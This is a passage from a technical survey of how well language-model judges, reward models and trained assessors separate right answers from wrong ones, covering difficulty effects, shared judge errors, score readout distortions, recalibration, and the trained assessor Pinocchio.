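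Some of this effect may come from judges being more lenient toward stronger subjects. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested 19 reward models, models trained to score responses, on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each subject so that 90% of its right answers passed, and the number fell to 9 of 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had scored the stronger subject's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. The same thing could explain much of Zhou and colleagues' result, because their judges also accepted more of the right answers from strong subjects. Yes-or-no verdicts don't show how a judge would have ranked the answers it accepted, so they can't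 settle this.

The judge's ability to solve problems helped most on those of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured performance by balanced accuracy, which equals AUROC for yes-or-no verdicts. On problems with a success rate of 40% to 50%, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's ability to solve problems. On hard problems, with a success rate of 10% to 30%, it levelled off at about 0.65 in maths and hardly rose in the other two areas. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o therefore made little difference on the hardest problems. This makes sense if even the better judges fail to solve most of these problems and the wrong answers look right. It is harder to explain if only the judge's general ability matters.

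Graded scores for right answers show the same effect of difficulty. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) asked the language model DeepSeek-Chat to rate, from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's solutions to problems from MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes. The last column of the table below shows the Brier score from always giving the base rate.

| Difficulty | Base rate | Mean score, right answers | Mean score, wrong answers | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of base rate |
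|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0.922 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Level 3 | 0.827 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Level 5 | 0.479 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.203 | 0.250 |

The gap between the mean scores of right and wrong answers shrank from 0.57 at Level 2 to 0.37 at Level 5 because right answers got lower scores on harder problems. Wrong answers also got slightly lower scores, which by itself would have widened the gap.

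At least half of the Level 5 scores were below 0.16 or above 0.84, so their average of about 0.44 does not mean that the judge was unsure about most answers. Scores were closer to one half on harder problems, but they were still far from it at Level 5, where the average distance was 0.36, compared with 0.47 at Level 2.

At Level 2, the judge had its highest AUROC, but its Brier score was worse than that of always predicting the base rate. That baseline is hard to beat when so few answers are wrong.

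### Wrong answers that most judges accept

A judge that lacks the skill to find a mistake usually seems to accept the answer. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, which gives the verdicts an AUROC of about 0.71.

The judges also tended to accept the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at the average rate, the share would have been only about 15%. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges therefore didn't help. It accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.71.

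More votes did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using nine calls instead of one cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised acceptance of right ones. Voting removes mistakes that judges make independently, so it helps less when they share more of their mistakes.

The 50.7% figure is an example of how lack of skill can produce a number near one half. If the score is the share of judges that say "yes", wrong answers in this set score 0.507 on average. But each judge said "yes" to some wrong answers and "no" to others, and none reported 0.5.

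More recent models have the same problem. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, which produced 413,562 verdicts. The judges saw the question, the options and the option the other model had chosen. Most judges were usually right, but some accepted a large share of the wrong answers.

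Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but a judge that always said "yes" would have been right on 80.5%, because GPT-5.5 answered that share of the questions correctly. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones would also be right about 84% of the time, with an AUROC of only 0.675.

Choi and colleagues tested whether judges could reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a subject's accuracy. People still have to label some answers to measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Even under ideal conditions, using a judge reduced the number of labels needed for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and subject. Using Claude Sonnet 5 to judge GPT-5.5 would have required about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly. On MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images, using a judge didn't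 reduce the number for any pair.

Low overall ability can't be the reason in Claude Sonnet 5's case, since it correctly answered 87% of the questions it completed, a higher share than GPT-5.5. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how often it can answer the questions that the subject got wrong, where it has to mark the subject's answer as incorrect.

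These results fit the view's claim that an assessor cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones on problems it cannot solve. They don't explain scores near one half, because the judges gave confident verdicts that were too often wrong.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

An obvious objection is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but one multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. Zhou and colleagues give this kind of example and one from convex optimisation, where a second set of numbers, called a dual certificate, can prove that no better solution exists.

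The objection is right for tasks like these, where a checker can test an answer without already knowing the right one. A completed Sudoku grid is another case, because a checker only has to confirm that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. But to know that a single digit in a half-empty grid is right, a checker usually has to rule out the alternatives, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. Kiyani and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Chat this harder version, with 4×4 grids.

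Many questions in assessor research offer no shortcut for checking an answer. A judge that doesn't know a historical fact has nothing to check a date against. If a subject gives only the letter of a multiple-choice option, as in Choi and colleagues' study, the judge has to answer the question itself or guess. Written reasoning gives the judge more to check, and one false step can be enough to reject a proof, but accepting the proof still requires checking every step.

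Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared checking and solving in *JudgeBench*. They assumed that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also have trouble telling its own right answers from its wrong ones. They therefore sampled several GPT-4o responses to each of a set of hard questions and built 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response to the same question. The judge compared the responses in each pair twice, once in each order, and scored a point only if it preferred the right response without contradicting itself.

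GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe the lower figure as no better than random guessing. That holds for a judge that picks a response at random and sticks with it, which would score 50%, but a judge that flips a coin each time would score only 25%. A later version of the paper reports 80.9% for o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

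Four models judged the pairs and also tried to solve the underlying problems. For three of them, overall accuracy on the two tasks differed by no more than about two points, and the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was better at judging. The results differed more by subject. In maths, GPT-4o judged 75% of the pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the problems. In coding, it judged 60% correctly and solved 74%. The other three models showed the same pattern. A judge choosing between two responses can be right by luck much more often than a solver can, so the maths result may overstate how much easier checking is, and the coding result is more surprising.

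Coding is a standard example of a task that is easy to check, but that assumes someone runs the code, and JudgeBench's judges could only read it. Running tests helps but doesn't remove the problem, because a fixed set of tests, like a judge, misses a larger share of the mistakes of a better programmer. Iyengar took programs that a larger set of tests had shown to be wrong and counted how many passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The share that passed was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, the weakest model tested, and 31% for GPT-4o.

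### Judges that don't use what they know

A judge's verdicts can also be less accurate than what it has learned would allow. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested three ways of using a second model to check a subject's answer, all with models of at most 8 billion parameters. One is to prompt the second model to say whether the answer is right and take the probability of "yes". Another is to have it answer the question itself and check whether the two answers match. The last, cross-model perplexity, is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token that the second model assigns to the subject's answer. A high value means the answer is improbable under the second model, which suggests a mistake.

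The table shows the average AUROC on general-knowledge questions (MMLU), trivia questions with and without a supporting passage (TriviaQA), and school maths problems (GSM8K). It covers pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
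| Compare answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |

Asking directly worked barely better than chance on three of the four sets, although the same models contained enough information to separate right from wrong answers fairly well. On GSM8K, much of the advantage of comparing answers probably comes from extra computation, because the second model writes out a solution before answering. Extra computation can't be the whole explanation, since perplexity takes about as much computation as the direct question and did far better on MMLU and both versions of TriviaQA.

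The alternative methods still depend on the second model's knowledge. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA, where the two had almost the same accuracy, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that the two models share.

Near-chance verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a judge lacks the skill to do better, and the near-chance prompted judge in Hayes and colleagues' study may be another case of unused ability. Having the judge answer the questions itself would help test this. If comparing its answers with the subject's separates right answers from wrong ones much better than its verdicts do, the judge's answers contain useful information that its verdicts don't reflect.

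## The view that the score is distorted by how it is produced

According to the distortion view, an assessor may lose information when it converts its internal assessment into a score. It might separate right answers from wrong ones well internally and still report 0.52 for a right answer and 0.49 for a wrong one. A better way of reading out the score would then fix the problem without more evidence or ability.

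A judge can write its score as a number or pick a rating on a scale. A program can instead calculate the score by comparing the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens, taking the expected value over all the rating tokens, or running the judge repeatedly and averaging its verdicts. Trained assessors often have an extra output layer that produces the score directly.

Scoring an answer by the judge's most likely rating can give a right and a wrong answer the same score, even when the expected rating, computed from the same probabilities, would separate them. Suppose a judge gives ratings of 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15 for a right answer, and 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 for a wrong one. The most likely rating is 3 in both cases, which becomes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected ratings are 3.4 and 3.0, which become 0.60 and 0.50.

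### Written numbers and ratings

Judges that give scores by writing a number use some numbers far more often than others. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) shows this with unusual scoring ranges. When GPT-5-mini had to give a score between 6.2 and 7.2, it answered 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which is 0.80 when the range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On a range from 6.5 to 7.5, the same habit would put most scores at exactly 0.50, so a cluster near one half can result from the choice of range.

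Ratings also move toward the middle if a judge avoids the ends of the scale. If a judge uses only 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, its scores will stay between 0.25 and 0.75 after rescaling to 0–1, even if it ranks every answer correctly. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, found a mild form of this when they had five open models rate the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The most common human rating was 4, but four of the five models gave most responses a 3, which rescales to 0.75. These models avoided the top of the scale, but most of their ratings were still above the middle.

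Asato and colleagues also measured each model's bias toward particular numbers by asking it to pick numbers at random. Llama and Prometheus tended to pick the highest numbers, Gemma tended to pick numbers at both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral tended to pick 1. Adding the rating task's instructions changed these biases considerably. The researchers then corrected the ratings by lowering the probability of the numbers each model was biased toward and raising that of the others.

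On a task where models rate how similar two sentences are, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of the gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. On helpfulness, the average barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.138. The random-number test had shown little preference for 3, so the correction made a rating of 3 even more likely.

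With only "yes" and "no" as options, a correction of this kind adds the same constant to the log odds of every score, so the ranking of the answers does not change. With three or more options, it can raise one answer's expected rating more than another's and so change their order. The gains on sentence similarity therefore suggest that a preference for certain numbers can distort the ranking as well as the scale.

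### Ratings before and after alignment training

One possible cause of such habits is alignment training, which here means training a language model to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, compared four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after this training. The models rated translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words from 0 to 9, and each score was the average of ten samples.

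Before alignment training, the scores varied widely. Afterwards, many clustered around 8, including on datasets with quite different human scores. Sato and colleagues measured the clustering with kurtosis, which is high when most values sit in a narrow peak and a few lie far from it. For Gemma's ratings of English-to-German translations, kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128, and the correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

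That was an extreme case. Kurtosis rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset for grammar corrections, but in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair for translation. Correlation with human scores improved in 24 of those 28. Alignment training therefore often narrowed the ratings while making them more accurate overall, probably because the earlier versions didn't follow the rating instructions well.

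The study supports the idea that training can compress ratings, but it doesn't explain scores near one half, since 8 on a scale from 0 to 9 is 0.89. The study also used old models. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes output more random, reduced the clustering but mostly didn't improve the correlation. Changing the range of the scale sometimes helped more, although no single range worked best for every model and task.

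### Token probabilities

Token probabilities give finer scores than written verdicts, but dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" discards the size of that total. Probabilities of 0.54 for "yes" and 0.36 for "no" give a score of 0.60, and so do 0.0006 and 0.0004, even though in the second case the judge was almost certain to write something else.

A programming mistake can make every score exactly 0.5. Some models split an option that begins with a space into two tokens, the space and the option itself. If the program reads only the first token, "yes" and "no" get the same probability. On a five-point scale, equal probabilities give an expected rating of 3, the midpoint.

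*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) reproduced this problem with G-Eval, a method in which a language model rates summaries and the score is the expected rating. The test covered seven models and four qualities, such as fluency, with 1,600 ratings for each combination. Putting a space before each option made the first-token score constant in all 28 combinations. G-Eval's original options have distinct first tokens, and the rank correlations between their scores and human ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.63. Even so, the most likely token was never a valid rating in the 44,800 cases.

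Correcting for the order of the options can also move scores to the middle. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) put "correct" first in one version of the question and "incorrect" first in another, and averaged the results. A judge that always gives 0.9 to whichever option comes first would score every answer (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. The averaging correctly removes a preference unrelated to the answer. Leaving out this step lowered one judge's accuracy by 5.4 points on PPE, a benchmark that includes maths, science and coding problems.

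The judge's internal activations provide more direct evidence of a lost signal. *Auditing the Judge* compares the "yes" probability with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from the same judging pass. Three models judged their own answers to two sets of maths problems, and the probe had the higher AUROC in five of the six cases. The largest gap was for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, where the probe reached 0.865 and the "yes" probability reached 0.696.

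But the probe also learned from labelled answers, so its advantage may come partly from training. When the researchers tested each probe on the other set of problems, with some other settings also changed, its AUROC fell in all six cases, and in five it fell below that of the "yes" probability.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison has the same weakness. They used the same 27-billion-parameter base model and the same prompt for two assessors. The one that used token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.709 on PPE, and the one that used a trained output layer had 0.809. The gap shows that the readout matters, but training the output layer on other decision tasks could also have added ability.

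### Ties between different answers

Taking only the most likely rating discards the rest of the probabilities, so two different answers can tie. Kwok and colleagues give an example from Terminal-Bench, in which an AI agent had to speed up a slow database query. One attempt succeeded, and the other failed and never checked its new query against the real database. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored this pair 100 times.

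| Score | Successful attempt higher | Tied | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected value over 5 ratings | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected value over 20 ratings | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The judge's written reasoning reliably identified the missing check but called it a minor difference. Many of the ties were at the top of the scale, with both attempts scoring 5, so the problem was lost detail rather than scores near one half.

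Expected values removed the ties but ranked the attempts wrongly in 31 of the 100 runs with 5 ratings and in 23 of the 100 with 20 ratings. The most likely rating never ranked them wrongly, so averaging it over all 100 runs would also have put the successful attempt first. If each tie counts as half a success, the most likely rating had a success rate of 56% on a single run, compared with 69% and 77% for expected values. The difference between 5 and 20 ratings could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 6 percentage points.

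The advantage of expected values also appears in larger tests. The most likely ratings tied for 26.7% of pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, while the expected values never tied. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of responses in which people had marked one as better. The expected value was more accurate than the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons.

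Wang and colleagues also found that, on a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave both responses the same most likely rating in 17% of pairs. The expected rating picked the better response in 72% of these ties, so the discarded probabilities did contain useful information. A scale from 1 to 99 didn't recover this information. The most likely ratings still tied in 20% of pairs, perhaps because GPT-4o used a few numbers repeatedly.

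Using the expected rating also pulls scores toward the middle. Equal probabilities on 1 and 5 give the same expected rating as certainty about 3, and the expected rating can't reach either end of the scale unless all the probability is there. The expected rating usually preserves more of the ranking than the most likely rating does, but it doesn't guarantee calibrated scores.

### Averages of repeated verdicts

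A judge that guesses "yes" or "no" at random gives every answer an average score of about 0.5. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.16 with 10 guesses per answer and 0.05 with 100. Averaging more guesses moves the scores closer to one half without making them more informative.

Averaged verdicts near one half can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a judge model outputs "yes" with probability 0.55 for every right answer and 0.45 for every wrong one. A single verdict has an AUROC of 0.55. If the verdicts are independent, averaging 10 per answer raises the AUROC to about 0.67. Averaging 100 raises it to about 0.92, although nearly all of the resulting scores still lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

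Real judges gain less from repeated runs because they tend to repeat the same mistakes. When Kwok and colleagues increased the number of runs on Terminal-Bench from 1 to 16, the accuracy of the expected-value score rose only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Repeated runs improved the score based on the most likely rating by reducing ties to 5.5%, but 16 runs with that score were only about as accurate as one run with the expected-value score.

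### Output layers and penalties

A trained assessor often produces its score by applying the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), to a number z. At z = 0 the score is 0.5. New output layers usually start with weights near zero, so an assessor that has barely trained gives scores near 0.5 whatever the base rate of correct answers. For the score to match a base rate of 0.9, z has to reach ln 9, or about 2.2.

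Training can take many steps to move the score away from one half. Suppose the weights and the intercept, the constant part of z, start at zero, and only the intercept is learning. At a base rate of 0.9, the slope of the log loss is at first 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.001, 100 steps of gradient descent move the intercept to about 0.04 and the score to 0.51.

Penalties that keep weights small can hold the score there. Let c be the intercept and λ the strength of the penalty, and add λc²/2 to the average log loss. For an assessor with no useful inputs and a base rate of b, the loss is lowest when

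sigmoid(c) + λc = b.

If b = 0.5, the penalty has no effect because the best intercept is already zero. If b = 0.9, the score is 0.9 without a penalty, 0.78 with λ = 0.1 and 0.58 with λ = 1. Many training methods leave the intercept out of the penalty to avoid this pull toward one half.

An intercept that is too small shifts all the values of z equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. Shrinking all the other weights by the same factor narrows the spread of the values but also preserves the ranking. Untrained weights, however, give no useful ranking, and rescaling the scores can't replace training.

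Distortion from early stopping or a penalty on the intercept is easiest to recognise when the base rate is far from one half. A fully trained logistic model with an unpenalised intercept has an average score on its training data equal to the base rate of that data. If the base rate is 0.9 and the average score is 0.55, training stopped too early or the intercept was penalised. Noisy labels can also push scores toward one half, but the average score still equals the base rate of the noisy labels.

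### Scores that pile up near 0 and 1

Many readouts instead produce scores too close to 0 or 1. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against source documents and return its analysis and verdict in JSON, a structured text format. On three public datasets, between 99.4% and 100% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. This probability measures the model's confidence in its own verdict, so a confident "no" would correspond to a correctness score near 0.

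Writing out reasoning before the verdict can distort the score. Once a judge has written that a step is wrong and the answer therefore fails, it will almost certainly say "no". Suppose its reasoning supports an answer on 60% of runs and rejects it on 40%, and the final "yes" has a probability of 0.999 or 0.001 accordingly. Any single run looks certain, but the average over many runs is about 0.60. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the judge writes, so the probability of the last token doesn't show it.

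Wang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation. When GPT-4o rated responses on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over ratings averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Removing the reasoning raised the four judges' average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when their expected ratings were used, but by only 1.4 points when their most likely ratings were used. However, reasoning usually helped smaller judges choose directly between two responses.

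Probabilities above 0.999 can still rank answers if their small differences are informative. The log odds are 6.9 at 0.999 and 9.2 at 0.9999, so a recalibration rule could map these probabilities to well-separated scores. On the public datasets in Qi and colleagues' study, the differences were mostly uninformative, and the token probabilities predicted whether the judge's verdicts were right with AUROCs of 0.371, 0.523 and 0.511. On seven of the company's internal tasks, the AUROCs were higher, from 0.602 to 0.995.

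The judge's written analysis contained information that those probabilities lacked. Qi and colleagues measured features such as how many reasoning steps agreed with the verdict and how many quotations appeared in the source. A logistic regression on these features reached AUROCs of 0.717, 0.737 and 0.910 on the public datasets. The regression used labelled verdicts for training, but the features came from text the judge had already written. On one dataset, 59% of the wrong verdicts came from analyses that were largely consistent with the verdict, so this method would miss many of them.

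Judges can also avoid a middle verdict when it is available. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave fact-checking judges four options: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. For 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four judges chose "supported" or "refuted" between 21.3% and 48.0% of the time. When Xu asked the judges in a separate question whether the evidence conflicted, two of them identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen "supported" or "refuted".

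This supports the claim that judges can lose information when producing a verdict, but here the loss made the verdicts too decisive. Distortion can therefore move scores either toward or away from one half, so finding that a score is distorted doesn't by itself explain why it is near one half.

### The quantity an assessor learns to predict

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained assessors on 20 datasets of tabular data to predict the size of a subject's loss rather than whether its answer was correct. For classification, the loss depends on the probability the subject gave to the true class. This probability was rarely below 0.2 on most datasets, but on one called Higgs the values were centred around 0.5. An assessor that predicted this probability accurately would therefore give many scores near one half on Higgs because the subject was uncertain, even if the assessor was confident in its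 predictions.

The distribution the assessor has to learn depends on how the loss scores the probability of the true class. If that probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the logarithmic score drops from −2.30 to −4.61, while the quadratic score, which runs from −1 to 1, drops only from −0.62 to −0.96. A few confident mistakes therefore give the distribution of logarithmic scores a long tail, but their quadratic scores stay close to those of other mistakes.

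Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that an assessor sometimes predicts the measure its users care about better when it is trained on a different one. For example, training on the logarithmic score and converting the predictions often helped to predict the quadratic score. When the models being assessed predict numbers, a target that levels off for large errors worked well, perhaps because it reduced the influence of outliers.

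The loss used to train the assessor also affects its scores. Expected squared error is lowest when the score equals the true probability, whereas expected absolute error is lowest at the median outcome. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, the expected absolute error of a score q is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1. Two assessors with the same information could therefore report 0.6 if trained with squared error and 1 if trained with absolute error. The experiments used only tabular data, so they show how targets and losses can shape scores but not how often this affects assessors of language models.

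### What recalibration can restore

The distortion view can be tested by recalibrating the scores on labelled answers. If the readout has changed only the scale, the ranking is intact and recalibration will restore the spread. Assessor B in the earlier table is such a case, since its scores all lie near one half but rank the answers perfectly.

Agnihotri and Kapoor recalibrated scores with a common two-parameter rule, which multiplies the log odds of each score by a, adds b and converts the result back to a probability. When b is 0, scores move away from one half if a is above 1 and toward it if a is below 1. Their judge that used token probabilities gave scores that were too extreme on maths problems. The best a for these scores was 0.72, which would turn 0.9 into 0.83 if b were 0.

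A rule fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the rule fitted on maths to four other domains, the judge's ECE got worse in all four, rising from 0.199 to 0.300 on a test of instruction following. In all four domains, the same procedure improved the ECE of the assessor with the trained output layer.

Recalibration can't separate answers that have the same score. If a program rounds assessor B's scores to the nearest step of a five-point scale, all ten become 0.5 and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.50. The only remedy is to collect more detail from the judge, such as its token probabilities or the results of repeated runs.

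The near-chance judge in Hayes and colleagues' study doesn't fit the simple version of this view. Its scores barely ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, and rescaling the scores without changing their order can't improve that ranking. If the judge did have useful information about correctness, it was lost before the final score, and only a different way of getting a score from the same judge could recover it.

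## The view that better training gives assessors real discrimination

On this view, assessors give scores near one half because they have had too little training in predicting correctness. A prompted judge was trained to continue text and follow instructions, and little of that training tied its scores to whether another model's answers were right. Recalibration changes only the scale of the scores, but training on answers labelled right or wrong can change which answers score higher. If the view is right, such training should raise an assessor's AUROC on new questions even when its size and inputs stay the same.

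Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, tested an early version of this idea, called APRICOT. They fine-tuned a small language model, DeBERTaV3, on about 12,000 questions and one subject's answers to them. They grouped similar questions and used the subject's accuracy in each group as the target, rather than labelling each answer right or wrong. Across two subjects and two question-answering datasets, APRICOT's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.48 to 0.63 for the confidence that the subjects stated in words.

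APRICOT uses the same training target for right and wrong answers to similar questions, so training mainly rewards learning which questions are hard. A version trained on right-or-wrong labels did about as well in three of the four cases and worse in the fourth. Ulmer and colleagues also found that the assessor did fairly well when given only the question.

### Pinocchio's training

The most detailed evidence for the view comes from Pinocchio, the assessor built by Hayes and colleagues. Its input is the names of the benchmark and the subject, the question and the response, followed by a request to choose between "No" and "Yes". If the question comes with an image, the input includes that too. The researchers cut questions to 1,500 characters and responses to 800.

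They started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a language model that can read images, and trained it with log loss on its one-token verdict. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Three passes through the 32,419 responses took two to three hours on four GPUs.

Four of the seven subjects were strong models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3. The other three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, were weaker. The 20 benchmarks include olympiad maths, chemistry, legal and financial reasoning, and photographs taken by blind people. Just over half of the training responses are to questions with images.

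The researchers kept all responses to the same question together, in either the training set or the test set. If they had split the responses at random, the assessor could have been trained on one subject's answer to a question and tested on another subject's answer to the same question. A high AUROC might then have come from memorizing the question.

### Trained and untrained assessors

The table compares Pinocchio with three alternatives on the 1,953 test responses. The last row shows a constant score equal to the base rate of about 0.523.

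| Assessor | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (GPT-5-mini) | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Subject's stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence and response length, fitted to labels | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |
| Constant score | 0.500 | 0.249 | 0 |

Pinocchio's Brier score is about a third lower than the constant score's. Pinocchio and the judge have almost the same ECE, so Pinocchio's advantage is in discrimination, not calibration.

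The comparison with the judge probably overstates the effect of training. The judge wasn't given the names of the benchmark and the subject, and without them Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.813. The judge was also a different model from the one that Hayes and colleagues trained, so the comparison doesn't test the same model before and after training.

Some of the judge's weakness may come from how the researchers obtained its scores. They asked it for a probability, and if a reply contained no usable number, they scored it 0.8 for "yes" or "correct", 0.2 for "no" or "incorrect", and 0.5 for anything else. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's AUROC was 0.524 to 0.540. Response length had a similar AUROC, 0.566, but its interval was about three times as wide. The judge's narrow interval suggests that most of its scores were tied, in which case finer-grained scores might have separated correct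 from incorrect answers better.

Training on other kinds of decisions wasn't a good substitute. On the responses to text-only questions, Jev, the commercial decision model, had an AUROC of 0.666, compared with 0.868 for Pinocchio. Extra computation without training didn't work either. Hayes and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 700 hard questions and tested several scores based on how much the answers agreed. The best score had an AUROC of 0.574, while Pinocchio reached 0.811.

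Training helps less when an untrained score is already good. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) compares an untrained P(True) score for GPT-4.1's answers with a logistic regression trained on labelled answers. Training raised the AUROC from 0.632 to 0.780 on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, but only from 0.895 to 0.903 on SciQ, which has science questions. Even on SimpleQA, a measure of similarity between sampled answers reached 0.766 without any labels, so much of the improvement did not require training.

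### How much the benchmark alone explains

Knowing which benchmark a question comes from is a large advantage on a mixed test set. Subjects were right 17% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 88% of the time on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Based on the accuracies Hayes and colleagues report, an assessor that gave every response the average accuracy on its benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.75 and a Brier score of about 0.203. It would beat every alternative in the table except Pinocchio, even though it couldn't tell correct responses from incorrect ones within a benchmark.

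Comparing responses within each benchmark removes this advantage, and Pinocchio's AUROC then averages 0.793. Pinocchio therefore does much more than recognise benchmarks, but the AUROC of 0.863 overstates how well it would rank responses to questions of a single type.

Removing the labels is a weaker check, because a question's wording often reveals its benchmark. With only the subject's name removed, the AUROC was 0.850, so most of the fall to 0.813 with both labels removed seems to come from losing the benchmark's name.

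### Whether Pinocchio uses the response

Even within one benchmark, an assessor can do well by recognising hard questions. To remove this advantage, Hayes and colleagues compared responses to the same question, using the 397 questions that had both right and wrong responses (2,389 responses). Pinocchio's average AUROC was 0.726, while any assessor that used only the question would score 0.5.

They also ran a permutation test, keeping Pinocchio's scores fixed and repeatedly shuffling the "correct" and "incorrect" labels among the responses to each question, so each question kept the same number of correct responses. The AUROC over all these responses was 0.742 with the real labels, higher than in any of the shuffles.

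Neither result proves that Pinocchio uses the text of the response, because it is also given the subject's name. If Claude Opus 5 is right more often than GPT-5-mini, an assessor could rank their responses better than chance from the names alone.

In a third test, Hayes and colleagues replaced each response with the other subjects' responses to the same question but kept the original name, so a ranking based only on names would fail. Over 14,687 combinations of response and name, Pinocchio's scores predicted whether the inserted response was correct with an AUROC of 0.705. But if this figure pools all the questions, it could partly reflect Pinocchio recognising which questions are easy.

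Shortening the responses provides simpler evidence. Cutting them to 200 characters lowered the overall AUROC from 0.863 to 0.790, although the questions and names stayed the same. Allowing 1,600 characters raised it to 0.869. Pinocchio also kept an AUROC of 0.805 when the researchers left the question blank but included the benchmark's name.

Together, these tests make it very likely that Pinocchio uses the content of the response, but they don't show which features it relies on. It doesn't seem to rely mainly on tone, because adding or removing phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. Response length alone is also a weak predictor.

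### Small assessors can work well

The assessor's size made almost no difference. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.857, 0.863 and 0.859. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.861, although the researchers tested it only on text questions.

A model that small could probably answer few of these questions itself, so its success is evidence against a strict version of the ability view, in which an assessor can't judge what it can't solve. The small assessor has probably learned which kinds of question and response tend to go with mistakes. These patterns can be very useful even if the assessor doesn't check the reasoning.

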